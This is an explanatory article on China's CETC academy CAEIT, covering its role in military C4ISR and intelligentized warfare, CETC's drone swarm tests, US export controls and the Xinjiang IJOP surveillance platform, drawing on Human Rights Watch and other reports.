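# The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology and its research on intelligentized warfare

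## What the academy is and how its command systems relate to intelligentized warfare

The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (CAEIT) is a research institute in Beijing that designs military information systems, the networks that connect radars, command posts and weapons. Its Chinese name is 中国电子科学研究院, which engineers shorten to 电科院. It belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group, and also studies how Chinese defence electronics should develop. Analysts outside China follow the academy because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants to move towards "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), in which artificial intelligence takes part in sensing, deciding and acting. Such a force depends on networks like those the academy designs.

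### Origins and place in CETC

In autumn 2016 the academy sent a recruitment notice to Chinese universities under its full corporate name, 中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院. In the notice, it described itself as CETC's overall systems institute (总体研究院), with more than a thousand staff. It did strategy research for defence electronics and designed, developed and integrated large information systems. It also listed aircraft mission electronics among the fields in which it had produced results.

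In the Chinese defence industry, an "overall" institute starts from the military customer's needs, divides the job into subsystems, specifies how they must connect, and assembles the parts that specialist institutes deliver. That work needs fewer people than building the parts. According to a 2024 Southeast University (东南大学) brochure for graduate training with CETC, the group's 14th Research Institute, which specialises in radar and is based in Nanjing, had more than 5,000 staff. The whole group had 140,493 employees, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation*, so roughly one in a hundred worked at the academy.

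The academy is older than its parent company, CETC. Guo Naichen (郭乃晨), an assistant engineer at the academy, dates its founding to 1984, when Jiang Zemin, later China's leader, was minister of the electronics industry and took a direct interest in the project. This is an insider's account, as Guo was secretary to one of the academy's former presidents, but the date fits the academy's own statement in 2016 that it was more than 30 years old. The academy later came under the Ministry of Information Industry. In March 2002 the state combined that ministry's electronics institutes and their firms into CETC, which started with 46 institutes and 26 companies, according to CERNET (2002), the website of China's academic network. *A Model Company* (Luce 2012) counted CETC among China's ten official defence conglomerates, with the declared aims of making advanced electronics for the military and putting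 civilian technology to use. CETC's annual revenue had reached 204 billion yuan by 2017, according to its own figures (CETC 2019).

Guo worked for the academy's president, Tong Zhipeng, a radio engineer with a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin who had designed field radios for the Chinese troops in Korea. Tong took over the academy in 1987 and decided that it should focus on "integration". According to Guo, Tong was the first person in China to use the term "integrated electronic information system" (综合电子信息系统), which means designing radars, radios and command posts from the top down as parts of one system. Armies had usually bought each separately and tried to connect them afterwards. Tong won approval for the subsystems one by one. After 2000 he turned to the information grid, a shared network from which any authorised unit can draw data, and to airships that would carry electronics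 into the stratosphere.

Other CETC institutes build what such a design calls for. The 14th in Nanjing and the 38th in Hefei specialise in radar, and the 28th, also in Nanjing, specialises in command-and-control systems. Readers can learn little about the academy from reports about these institutes. For example, in July 2026 Xi Jinping presented China's highest science award to Ben De, who has worked since the 1960s on phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning the antenna (China Daily, *Radar expert's contributions laid basis for nation's defense systems*, 2026). Ben belongs to the 14th institute, according to China Electronics News (2026), so the award recognised CETC work done outside the academy.

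### Bodies with similar names

English-language accounts often confuse the academy with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院). CAICT is a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and older texts call it the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, according to New America's *Profile* (2018). It dates from 1957 and helps write standards and test products in fields from 5G to AI and cybersecurity, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*. Readers who go by the initials may therefore underestimate how likely a Chinese report on AI security is to come from CAICT.

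CETC also has a separate Information Science Academy (信息科学研究院) in Beijing, which is even easier to confuse with the academy because its Chinese name differs from the academy's corporate name by only two characters. In a recruitment notice, 中国电子科技集团公司信息科学研究院 (2017) gave its founding date as 27 August 2013 and its staff as 160, with an average age of 32. It was hiring researchers for AI and big data. Its mission was to do basic and "disruptive" research and to manage CETC's innovation funds.

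Translation also causes confusion, because the academy's official English name contains "information technology" but its Chinese name has only "electronic science". As a result, it also appears in English under literal translations such as "Electronic Science Research Institute". The street address is usually enough to identify it. In 2016 the academy gave its address as 11 Shuangyuan Road, in the Badachu high-tech park in Shijingshan district. OpenSanctions' *China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*, an entry in a database of sanctions and export controls, lists the same address under the names CAEIT and CETC CAEIT.

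### How a C4ISR system works

Tong's "integrated electronic information system" corresponds closely to what Western armed forces call C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). C4ISR covers everything from the first sign of a target to the judgement that a weapon has dealt with it. Suppose a hostile aircraft flies towards a coast at 250 metres per second, 100 metres above the sea. The figures that follow are illustrative.

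The curvature of the earth hides low targets from distant radars. Engineers approximate the radar horizon in kilometres as 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A coastal radar 20 metres up can detect the intruder at about 60 kilometres, which leaves the defenders four minutes. For a radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the horizon is about 430 kilometres away, which gives them almost half an hour if the radar is powerful enough.

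The academy's best-known engineer, Wang Xiaomo, made his name in this field. Jia Yanning, Sun Houjun and colleagues (2026), in *电磁筑基，预警长空*, traced his career from the 14th institute to the 38th, which he came to direct, and then to the academy, where he was executive vice-president and later honorary president. In 1994 China began a joint project with Israel for an early-warning aircraft. Wang was chief designer on the Chinese side, and he also kept a domestic team working on the same problem. American pressure halted the project in 2000, the parties cancelled the contract in 2002, and little more than a year later China had its own prototype. It became the KJ-2000, which has three fixed radar arrays inside a disc above the fuselage. The smaller KJ-200 followed, and then the KJ-500.

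Wang also pressed for two chief designers on the programme, one for the aircraft and one for its electronic mission system, so that the electronics would not come second to the airframe. Jia and colleagues, writing a tribute from Wang's old university, credited several hundred organisations with the KJ-2000 but did not divide the work among CETC's institutes. The aircraft is therefore good evidence of the academy's field of expertise, but weaker evidence of which parts the academy built.

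Information fusion combines reports from several sensors into a single track. When a ground radar and a patrol ship pick up the same intruder, software first has to establish that the echoes come from one aircraft. If an early-warning aircraft can place the target to within 300 metres and a ground radar to within 400 (as standard errors, independent of each other), the best combination gives the first measurement a weight of 0.64 and the second 0.36, and the error falls to 240 metres. The gain disappears if the data arrive late, because the intruder moves two and a half kilometres in ten seconds. Shared clocks, shared message formats and fast links therefore matter as much as good radars. In 2016 the academy sought ten people with doctorates to work on the architecture of integrated systems, and it preferred candidates who had done research in radar, electronic countermeasures or information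 fusion.

**Decision.** The track appears on a map in a command post or aboard the early-warning aircraft, next to friendly forces and civil air routes. A commander judges whether the tracked aircraft is hostile and whether to engage it. One of the jobs advertised in the academy's notice was for a specialist in military maps and in displays of the command and intelligence picture. The command post as a whole is closer to the 28th institute's speciality.

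In the assignment step, the commander's staff choose a weapon that can reach the target in time, such as an airborne fighter or a shore-based missile battery, and send it the target's track over a data link. If each missile has a 70 per cent chance of hitting and failures are independent, firing two together raises the chance of at least one hit to 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent.

The sensors then look again to assess whether the first missile hit. If the target's track has vanished, the battery can save its second missile. Firing the second missile only after a miss gives the same 91 per cent chance of a hit as firing both at once, but uses 1.3 missiles on average instead of two. This works only if the second look comes quickly enough to leave time for another shot.

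The aircraft, ship, command post and missile battery could each work alone, but joined in this way they form what military engineers call a system of systems, in which separate sensors, networks, command posts and weapons act as one force. The battery can fire at something its own radar cannot detect, and if the early-warning aircraft has to withdraw, the ship can still supply a track, though a poorer one. For this to work, someone must settle in advance what data each part sends, in what form and to whom. That is the overall institute's job, which is how an organisation that makes few weapons can have a large influence on how weapons work together.

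### From informatized to intelligentized war

Chinese military writing commonly divides modern war into three stages. In mechanized warfare (机械化战争), engines, armour and firepower decide the outcome. In the coastal example, a radar operator would have read the intruder's position off a screen and telephoned it to a control room, where someone would have marked it on a map. A fighter pilot would then have searched for the intruder by eye. Informatized warfare (信息化战争) uses the data links described above and favours the side that has the better shared picture and can act on it sooner. Jia and colleagues place the early-warning aircraft in this stage, as an airborne hub for warning, command, communications and control. Intelligentized warfare is the stage Chinese planners expect next. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon, and war as still moving towards the informatized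 form.

The same interception would keep its five steps. At detection, a learning system could control where and for how long the radar searches, and pick out weak echoes from sea clutter. At fusion, besides tracking the aircraft's position and speed, it could estimate the aircraft's type and the pilot's intentions from the flight path and radio emissions. Before the commander decides, software could propose several responses and simulate their possible outcomes. Assignment might involve a group of uncrewed aircraft that divide the search and the attack among themselves, which was one idea behind the drone swarm tests that CETC took part in from 2016. Afterwards, image recognition could compare pictures from before and after the strike, and the result would go directly into the next plan.

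Some of these methods are older than the vocabulary suggests. The weighting in the fusion example is standard statistics, and armed forces have long used optimisation software to match weapons to targets. AI makes a larger difference in tasks for which nobody can write the rules beforehand, such as recognising an unfamiliar aircraft or guessing an opponent's plan.

Commanders also have most reason to be careful with guesses of that sort. Suppose that a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, for civil and hostile aircraft alike, and that 990 of the 1,000 tracks in the area are civil. It will correctly flag about ten hostile aircraft and wrongly flag about ten airliners, so half of its alarms will be false. Someone still has to weigh each alarm against other evidence, and people remain responsible for the aim of the operation, the rules for opening fire and any mistakes. But once the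 other four steps take seconds, a commander who needs a minute to think becomes the slowest part of the system, and the temptation grows to approve whatever the software proposes or to authorise whole classes of action in advance. Either practice can preserve the commander's formal role while losing much of the judgement that role was meant to protect.

The academy's established work provides what military AI needs to operate more than it provides the AI itself. A model that estimates intent needs tracks from many sensors in a common format, and its proposals are of little use unless a link carries them to a weapon. Because the academy designs those connections, it seems reasonable to infer that it has a say in where AI is added to them, though this is based on its function and not on any known AI system of its own.

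### The academy up to 2026

AI was already part of the academy's hiring in 2016. The largest group of posts in that year's recruitment notice, thirteen for people with doctorates, concerned the gathering, processing and use of intelligence. AI was one of the acceptable research fields, along with image processing, data mining and distributed systems. Seven more posts called for skills that could include AI and operations research, with a preference for "military enthusiasts" who knew foreign equipment. Another four covered uncrewed systems, including their planning and coordination. The notice shows what the academy wanted to be able to do, but not whether a command product followed. Neither the notice nor the accounts of Tong's and Wang's careers name one.

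The staff figure comes from the same notice and is a decade old, so it is a poor guide to the academy's present size. In 2016 the academy listed three members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as its own: Wang, Tong and the radar engineer Wu Manqing. Wang died in March 2023, and the engineering academy had removed Wu from its roster by March 2026, as Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) reported. The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology appears on US and Canadian government lists of organizations that warrant caution in trade or research.

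The more recent record is fuller for CETC as a group. In Southeast University's 2024 brochure, the group claimed strength in command and control and in early warning, and said it was starting new lines of work in AI. One project offered to graduate students dealt with brain-like chips for general AI and "human-machine hybrid systems". The brochure assigned its projects to five numbered institutes, including the 14th, and to CETC's chip academy, but none to CAEIT. Two other project titles had rows of the letter X in place of the name of a programme or piece of equipment.

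## Drone swarm tests, civilian technology and US export controls

CETC publicised four drone swarm tests between 2016 and 2020. Drones that take off together are a swarm only if they share information and coordinate their actions. Some press reports credit the academy with the two later tests, but credit the two earlier ones only to CETC as a group.

### From 67 drones to 200

CETC made the first test public in November 2016 at the air show in Zhuhai, in southern China. The state broadcaster CGTN reported that the test involved 67 fixed-wing drones and beat a US Navy record of 50. CETC's partner was Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Lin and Singer's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*. The partners released a video of unarmed drones flying in patterns that the drones' own network generated. The video also included a computer-animated sequence of drones finding a missile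 launcher in a city and diving into it.

*中國大陸無人機「集群作戰」發展之研究* (2021), by the Taiwanese officers Chen Jinping and Xu Mingjing, lists saturation attack among the tasks the 67 drones had completed, along with formation take-off, collision avoidance and a self-organising network with no central node. If Lin and Singer are right, the attack happened only on screen. Neither account describes the launcher.

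CETC announced the next test, with 119 drones, on 10 June 2017, according to Wei and Ma (2017), in *中国又创新记录!119架无人机“群飞”领先美国*. Catapults launched the drones in quick succession, and the drones then assembled in the air, split into groups for several targets and practised encirclement. Feng (2017), in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, reported that the catapults were large rubber bands that launched one model-sized aircraft at a time. People's Daily (2017) reported that early prototypes had gone out of control and fallen into valleys and reservoirs, and that team members took risks to retrieve them for their data. CETC's own figure for the test was 119 drones, but Lin and Singer give 117.

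Reports differ on the date of the 200-drone test. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported the record on 16 May 2018. *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box*, from the US defence news site The War Zone, puts the test four months after June 2017, which would be October. Tate (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, and the South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* both give November 2017.

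*中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行* (Ma 2018) reports that CETC presented the result at an AI event in Beijing on 14 May 2018. It dates the contest for the record between China and the United States to 2015–2017, with a final figure of 200 drones. The flight therefore took place in autumn 2017, most likely in November, and Yicai was reporting the later announcement. None of these reports describes the launcher or names a partner.

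TWZ and the South China Morning Post credit the academy with the 200-drone test, while Tate, Yicai and Ma credit CETC. For the 119-drone test, People's Daily, CGTN and Air Recognition's *CETC successfully launches record-breaking drone swarm* name only CETC. One team, perhaps the academy's, may have run the 67-, 119- and 200-drone tests. People's Daily credited the same team with the 67- and 119-drone flights and identified engineer Zhao Yanjie as the project leader, and Yicai quoted Zhao in 2018. But that quotation closely resembles one from June 2017, so it may be recycled, and neither People's Daily nor Yicai named the CETC institute where Zhao worked.

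### The 2020 test: claims and footage

The test of September 2020 used loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. CETC released footage on 13 October, according to Tate. The footage shows a six-wheeled Dongfeng Mengshi military vehicle carrying a box of 48 launch tubes. TWZ also identified two helicopter launches, one from a tube fixed to a Bell 206L and the other from a tube dropped by a second helicopter, apparently a Robinson. An operator directs the drones from a tablet, and their cameras zoom in on mock targets.

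A full truck would carry 48 drones, but the footage shows at most 11 flying in formation. Tate called this a "small swarm". Coverage of this test also includes the figure of 200, but in TWZ and the South China Morning Post it refers to the 2017 flight.

The academy's part in the 2020 test is less certain than many retellings suggest. TWZ wrote that the academy "reportedly" carried it out. The South China Morning Post credited an unnamed research institute under CETC, and Tate credited CETC itself. The video's Chinese title, 中国电科陆空协同固定翼无人机“蜂群”系统 (a land-air fixed-wing swarm system), also mentions only CETC.

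Opinions differed on how soon the weapon would be ready for use. Tate cited the Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology*, which expected the truck-mounted system to enter PLA service soon. A military insider told the South China Morning Post that the work was still at an early stage. The insider worried most that an enemy could jam the drones' communications, and the PLA had also found its AI too slow to react. TWZ thought the launcher looked mature but left open whether the PLA had a working swarm. The footage fits both views, since a launcher can be ready for production well before the software that coordinates the drones.

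### Coordination and formation flying

Quadcopters can hover, so a programmer can set each one's route in advance and produce an impressive display without any drone detecting the others. Fixed-wing drones have to keep moving to stay in the air. Each therefore needs to know its neighbours' positions and headings, as the Chinese air force expert Fu Qianshao told Wei and Ma. Fu concluded that fixed-wing drones in formation must communicate with one another. This is a reasonable inference for a tight formation, but satellite navigation and well-separated routes could also prevent collisions.

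A group's response to events outside its flight plan would be better evidence of coordination. Fu's examples include a formation that splits around an obstacle and rejoins, closes the gap when it loses members, or reorganises when the target changes. Chen and Xu describe how this can work without a central controller. Each drone follows a few simple rules: fly in the same direction as its neighbours, stay close to them and avoid hitting them. If an enemy destroys some of the drones, the rest reorganise and continue the mission.

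Local rules like these become more important as the group grows. If every drone in a group of 200 exchanged data with every other, there would be 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 links, compared with at most 1,200 if each tracked only its six nearest neighbours. Eleven drones have only 55 possible links, which a single ground computer could manage. A formation of 11 is therefore little evidence of whether the same method would work for hundreds.

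TWZ describes the drones in the 2020 video flying together and approaching their targets, but mentions no unexpected event. The drones could have done this by dividing the work among themselves or by following targets and routes that a person had assigned. To tell the difference, an observer would need a record of the data that passed between the drones, or a trial in which someone removed a drone or cut the operator's link halfway through. The US military's test of 103 Perdix micro-drones in October 2016 was meant to check collective decisions and formation repair as well as formation flight, according to *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

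CETC set a stricter standard in a contest it announced in May 2018. Under the rules Ma described, the drones had to fly without human intervention from take-off to landing, and without satellite positioning. In one event, a dense formation raced through four randomly placed gates. In another, the drones searched an area for targets and lost points for hitting decoys. In the last, they had to dock one at a time with a lead drone in flight. The contest shows what CETC wanted swarms to do, but it is not evidence that its own drones could do it.

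### The 200-drone test of January 2026

In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 fixed-wing drones. DroneXL (2026) reported that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had conducted the test and that the drones had taken off from several vehicles at once. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said that the drones negotiated with one another and that the university's team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electronic interference. Xiang said the algorithm allowed drones to keep planning their own routes and searching an area together. That would go well beyond formation flying and would address the jamming problem of 2020, but the account comes from the university that ran the test.

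The launch vehicle, called Swarm I, can launch 48 drones at once, according to Tom's Hardware, so a flight of 200 would need at least five vehicles. Rediff's account does not identify the manufacturer or mention CETC or the academy. CETC may have built the Swarm I, since its 2020 truck also had 48 tubes, but other state groups make such launchers too. For example, TWZ's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China’s Big Arms Expo* (2022) describes an 18-tube vehicle from China South Industries Group.

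The defence university also does its own swarm research. It tested swarms in late 2017, separately from CETC, according to TWZ's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones*. Its researchers and a colleague at Peking University later published *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2019). The matching number of tubes is thus the only hint of a connection with CETC, and it is not evidence of a link to the academy in particular.

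### Military-civil fusion

CETC's June 2017 test used 119 drones of a commercial model made by Skywalker Technology, a company in Wuhan. CETC could therefore concentrate on launching the drones and controlling them as a group. This is a simple example of military-civil fusion (军民融合), China's policy of sharing technology, firms and research between the civilian economy and the military.

China's policy of military-civil fusion grew out of Deng Xiaoping's 1978 reforms, which encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. It is meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to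 make state arms groups compete with outside suppliers. Beijing now uses the term less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in its goals for the defence industry.

The swarm programme drew on outside help in other ways. The insider who spoke to the South China Morning Post said that the 2020 drones were commissioned under this policy. Dozens of teams had entered CETC's 2018 contest by mid-May, and the organisers promised to give the winning technology priority in Chinese air force projects.

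The documented partnerships are mostly with CETC as a group. Tsinghua University worked with CETC on the 2016 test, and PIESAT, a Shanghai-listed company that sells satellite data and AI software, has also partnered with the group, according to McFaul and colleagues. Tsinghua also won seven AI-related contracts directly from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, including one for a prototype that models cooperation among several agents and one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. None of these reports documents an AI partnership between the academy itself and a university or company.

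McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in those two years. CETC won 90, or about 3 per cent, the most of any state-owned enterprise, though the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. CETC's share of the money may be larger, because contracts with state-owned enterprises averaged about $747,000, against $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership. The study does not give the total value of CETC's contracts.

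Two CETC institutes stand out in the study. The 54th won seven contracts, including one for a drone control simulator. The 28th, named in the study as the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won five, including one worth $5.1 million for a system to collect and use big data. The study does not single out the academy. Since it counts subsidiaries' contracts under their parent and leaves out classified work, it cannot show how much military AI work the academy does.

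### US measures against CETC

The main US tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The department has added CETC's institutes and subsidiaries to it in several rounds.

| Date | CETC bodies | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 13th, 14th, 38th and 55th institutes | Risk of diversion to military use |
| August 2020 | Four subsidiaries | Helping to militarise artificial islands in the South China Sea |
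| August 2022 | 43rd and 58th institutes | Acquiring American goods for military modernisation |
| December 2022 | 28th institute and other subsidiaries | For the 28th: developing, making and acquiring AI chips for military modernisation |
| February 2023 | 48th institute | Supporting PLA aerospace programmes, including airships and balloons |
| May 2024 | Further CETC units | A round that mainly concerned quantum technology and the balloon programme |

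The 54th institute is also on the list, according to McFaul and colleagues. None of the reasons in the table concerns drone swarms.

In November 2020, President Trump also barred Americans from owning shares in companies that the Defense Department had linked to the PLA. The order covered CETC as a group, but it had little direct effect on the parent company because the Chinese state owns all of it.

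It is harder to establish whether the academy itself is on the US Entity List. The US and Canadian government lists that name it differ in legal effect, and only an entry on the Entity List triggers that list's licence requirement. Another CETC institute's listing does not cover the academy. An exporter would have to check the academy's names and address against the Entity List, a supplement to part 744 of the US export regulations.

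The Commerce Department tried to solve a related problem, that of subsidiaries, with its Affiliates Rule. From 29 September 2025, the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together held at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly (Paul, Weiss, 2025). It was meant to close a loophole that companies had used to get round the controls, according to Cassidy Levy's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*. Under the rule, a company that the 28th institute owned would need a licence for the same goods as the institute itself, but the academy would not, because the rule depends on ownership and the two are sister institutes under CETC.

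The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year in November 2025, and China in return suspended the rare-earth export controls it had announced that October, as Squire Patton Boggs (2025) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force in December 2026, though existing Entity List entries still apply. On 9 November 2026, China also extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 US entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

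Supporters of the controls want to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons. McFaul and colleagues warn that the United States and its allies could unintentionally support China's military modernisation if they do not understand how the PLA obtains dual-use technology. The case for controls is strongest for parts that CETC cannot easily buy in China, and much weaker for small airframes like Skywalker's, which CETC can buy in Wuhan without an American licence.

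China rejects the US lists as illegitimate. In June 2026, after Washington added more firms to a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military, China's commerce ministry called the move a wrongful act and banned exports of dual-use goods to 10 US entities, including Red Cat Holdings and Teal Drones, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reported that a Chinese expert called the US listings groundless and accused Washington of using sanctions to suppress Chinese companies. The dispute extended beyond CETC and did not address the Commerce Department's specific reasons for listing CETC's institutes.

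There is little direct evidence of what the controls have achieved. The 28th institute won its five AI-related contracts after the department listed it, but the controls restrict what an institute can buy from abroad, not what it can sell to the PLA. Most of the universities and private companies in McFaul and colleagues' study face no US sanctions, so the PLA has other suppliers. Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, spoke of "our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization", in remarks that CSET republished. The controls may still have raised CETC's costs or forced it to use weaker chips, but the contract notices do not record which components its institutes used.

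## The Xinjiang policing platform and its link to military information systems

CETC also builds information systems for the police. The best documented is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP, 一体化联合作战平台) in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police use the platform to gather data on residents and pick out people for officials to investigate. The campaign group Human Rights Watch traces the platform's design partly to the PLA's command networks. The academy may be connected to the platform through Wu Manqing, the radar engineer on its 2016 list of distinguished members. Wu was then CETC's chief engineer and had publicly described software of this kind.

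### From sensors to an officer's phone

Xinjiang's police began posting procurement notices for the platform in August 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018). The platform collects data from cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, that cover places such as supermarkets, schools and the homes of religious figures. Wifi sniffers record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supply number plate and identity card numbers, and the platform also draws on banking, health and vehicle records.

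Officials collect much of the rest in person. They visit some families every day and others once every two months, depending on how much they trust the family. One businessman had to state on a form how often he prayed and at which mosque. The platform also appears to receive package records. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) found fields for the recipient's name and phone number, X-ray images of the parcel, and photographs of it before and after opening.

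The platform links these records through each person's national identity number and flags activity it treats as abnormal. Triggers include using a phone registered to someone else, using an unusual amount of electricity, and staying abroad "too long". A phone that drops off the network can also set off an alert. A person can also come under suspicion because of someone else's behaviour, such as when a relative has a new phone number.

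The platform then sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The official sees who the person is and the reason for the alert, makes enquiries, and fills in a form that can cover the person's car, bank account, relatives and online accounts. The form also has a field for whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. The official then marks whether the police should investigate further. Officials are supposed to act on these leads the same day, and the app scores their performance.

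The app's code lists three possible actions for people the platform flags at a checkpoint: collect information, hold for questioning, or arrest immediately. Alim, a former detainee whose name Human Rights Watch changed, moved about freely for a week after his release, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police advised him to stay away from public places. Two witnesses told Human Rights Watch they had seen the platform generate lists of people for the police to round up, and one said those people could end up in prison or in "political education" camps. A flag did not lead automatically to detention, because officials also considered other information, such as conduct at compulsory study meetings.

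### One rule, step by step

Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have had equipment that reads number plates, and drivers have had to swipe their identity cards to buy fuel. If a woman borrows her brother's car and fills the tank, the station's equipment records the plate and her identity number, while the vehicle register links the plate to her brother's identity number. The rule compares the two identity numbers, and the platform creates an alert if they differ.

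An official then receives details of the mismatch and the times and frequency of petrol station visits. The official has to find out why someone else was driving, choose a reason from a menu and decide whether the matter is suspicious. For a similar alert, which covers second-hand cars and vehicles on a watch list, the menu includes borrowing from friends or family, business use and an unfinished change of ownership. That alert also requires the official to search the car and check phones for suspicious software, so an ordinary loan between relatives can lead to checks unrelated to the car.

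A rule like this needs no AI, but it can create a lot of work. For illustration, if a million cars each filled up twice a month, and someone other than the owner was driving 5 per cent of the time, the rule would produce 100,000 alerts a month. One Xinjiang official described colleagues who had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red.

### How Human Rights Watch examined the app

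Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officials' app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. The copy was version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017. The investigators read its code and rebuilt as many of its screens as they could, and a person who knew the app recognised the rebuilt screens. They had no username or password, so they never logged in, and they did not connect to the platform's servers. Some screens did not load, so the investigators had only the code for those.

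The central system therefore remained "largely a black box", and the investigators could not establish how far it used big-data algorithms. From the app, they concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple "if a, then b" conditional statements, and that it might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised.

That caution is justified, because very different software can produce the same alert. An alert about "unusual" electricity use could mean consumption above a fixed limit, or a departure from what a statistical model predicts for that household. The app can also contain code that it doesn't use. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face recognition from the Chinese company Face++, but later corrected the report because the company's code was present but did not work. The company said it had no relationship with the platform. The app did have working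 face-recognition functions for checking identity photographs.

On this evidence, the IJOP of 2017 was closer to an informatized system than an intelligentized one. Its power came from combining records that agencies had held separately and from having officials act on the results.

### Counter-terrorism and human rights

China presents such surveillance as a defence against the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang had suffered serious violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi. A government white paper of March 2019 said that nearly 13,000 terrorists had been arrested there since 2014. Some of the app's functions do fit this purpose. Officials had to check phones for violent recordings and watch for relatives of people who had blown themselves up.

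Most of what the app flags has no clear connection with violence, and much of it is legal in China. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on only one of the feedback forms and concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. According to the organisation's 2018 report, the two successes that Xinjiang's police publicised involved a petty thief and an unlawful financial transaction.

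An assessment published by the UN human rights office in August 2022 concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang in the name of fighting terrorism and "extremism". It also found that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups might amount to international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment, saying it was based on disinformation.

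Terrorism is also hard to predict from everyday data because it is rare. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, said in *China Tries Its Hand at Pre-Crime* (Oster and Zhai, 2016) that there were too few terrorist acts to model, however much other data the police collected. False alarms would also outnumber real ones far more heavily than in air defence. If 100 of Xinjiang's 22 million residents were planning an attack, a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag 99 of them and about 220,000 innocent people.

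### The military link

Human Rights Watch's case for the IJOP's military origin begins with the platform's name. An unnamed expert explained for the group's 2018 report that "integrated joint operations" is a PLA doctrine that depends on a C4ISR system of systems. Human Rights Watch repeated the point in a 2019 footnote, citing a study of PLA operations by Kevin McCauley. Both references support its description of the doctrine, but neither provides a design document or shared software that would connect the IJOP to a particular military system.

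Another sign of a possible link to military systems is that the platform's supplier, Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, was a wholly owned subsidiary of CETC, whose institutes design command networks for the PLA. When Wu described CETC's predictive software to reporters, he preferred to call it "a united information environment" rather than a big data platform. The phrase resembles Tong Zhipeng's "integrated electronic information system".

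The platform also follows much the same sequence as an air-defence network. It combines records from cameras, checkpoints and home visits into one profile, raises an alert when a rule is met, and uses the app to send a task to an official, who reports back. But air-defence software has only seconds to work, and all its measurements contain errors. The IJOP can usually match records by an exact identity number, and officials have until the end of the day to respond.

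Chinese police also had their own model. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield Project to give police forces a nationwide network, "integrated information platforms" and command centres. In 2003 the ministry began to adopt intelligence-led policing, an approach pioneered by British police in the 1990s that bases decisions mainly on shared intelligence. Human Rights Watch describes this history in its main text and the PLA doctrine only in the footnote.

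Police plans thus included pooled data and a central platform more than a decade before the IJOP, so the fusion of sensors is weak evidence of a military origin. The system's name and its builder, CETC, are better evidence, though a name is easy to borrow and CETC has many civilian customers. Most likely, the police brought the aim and the basic model, while CETC brought experience of integrating large systems, much of it military. This connection is looser than the one Human Rights Watch draws when it describes policing in Xinjiang as based on a military model. The influence also runs from the armed forces to the police, and it is not evidence that the PLA has used the IJOP's software or data.

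### The academy's part

Evidence about who made the app points to other parts of CETC. The app's code contained a copyright notice for Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, and its digital certificate matched the one on another of the company's apps. CETC owned Hebei Far East outright until 2017, when it sold the company to GCI Science & Technology. It kept a stake of nearly 40 per cent through its 7th and 14th institutes, according to Human Rights Watch. The group wrote to the chairmen of CETC and Hebei Far East about the app but had received no reply when it published. The United States had put Hebei Far East under export controls in August 2018.

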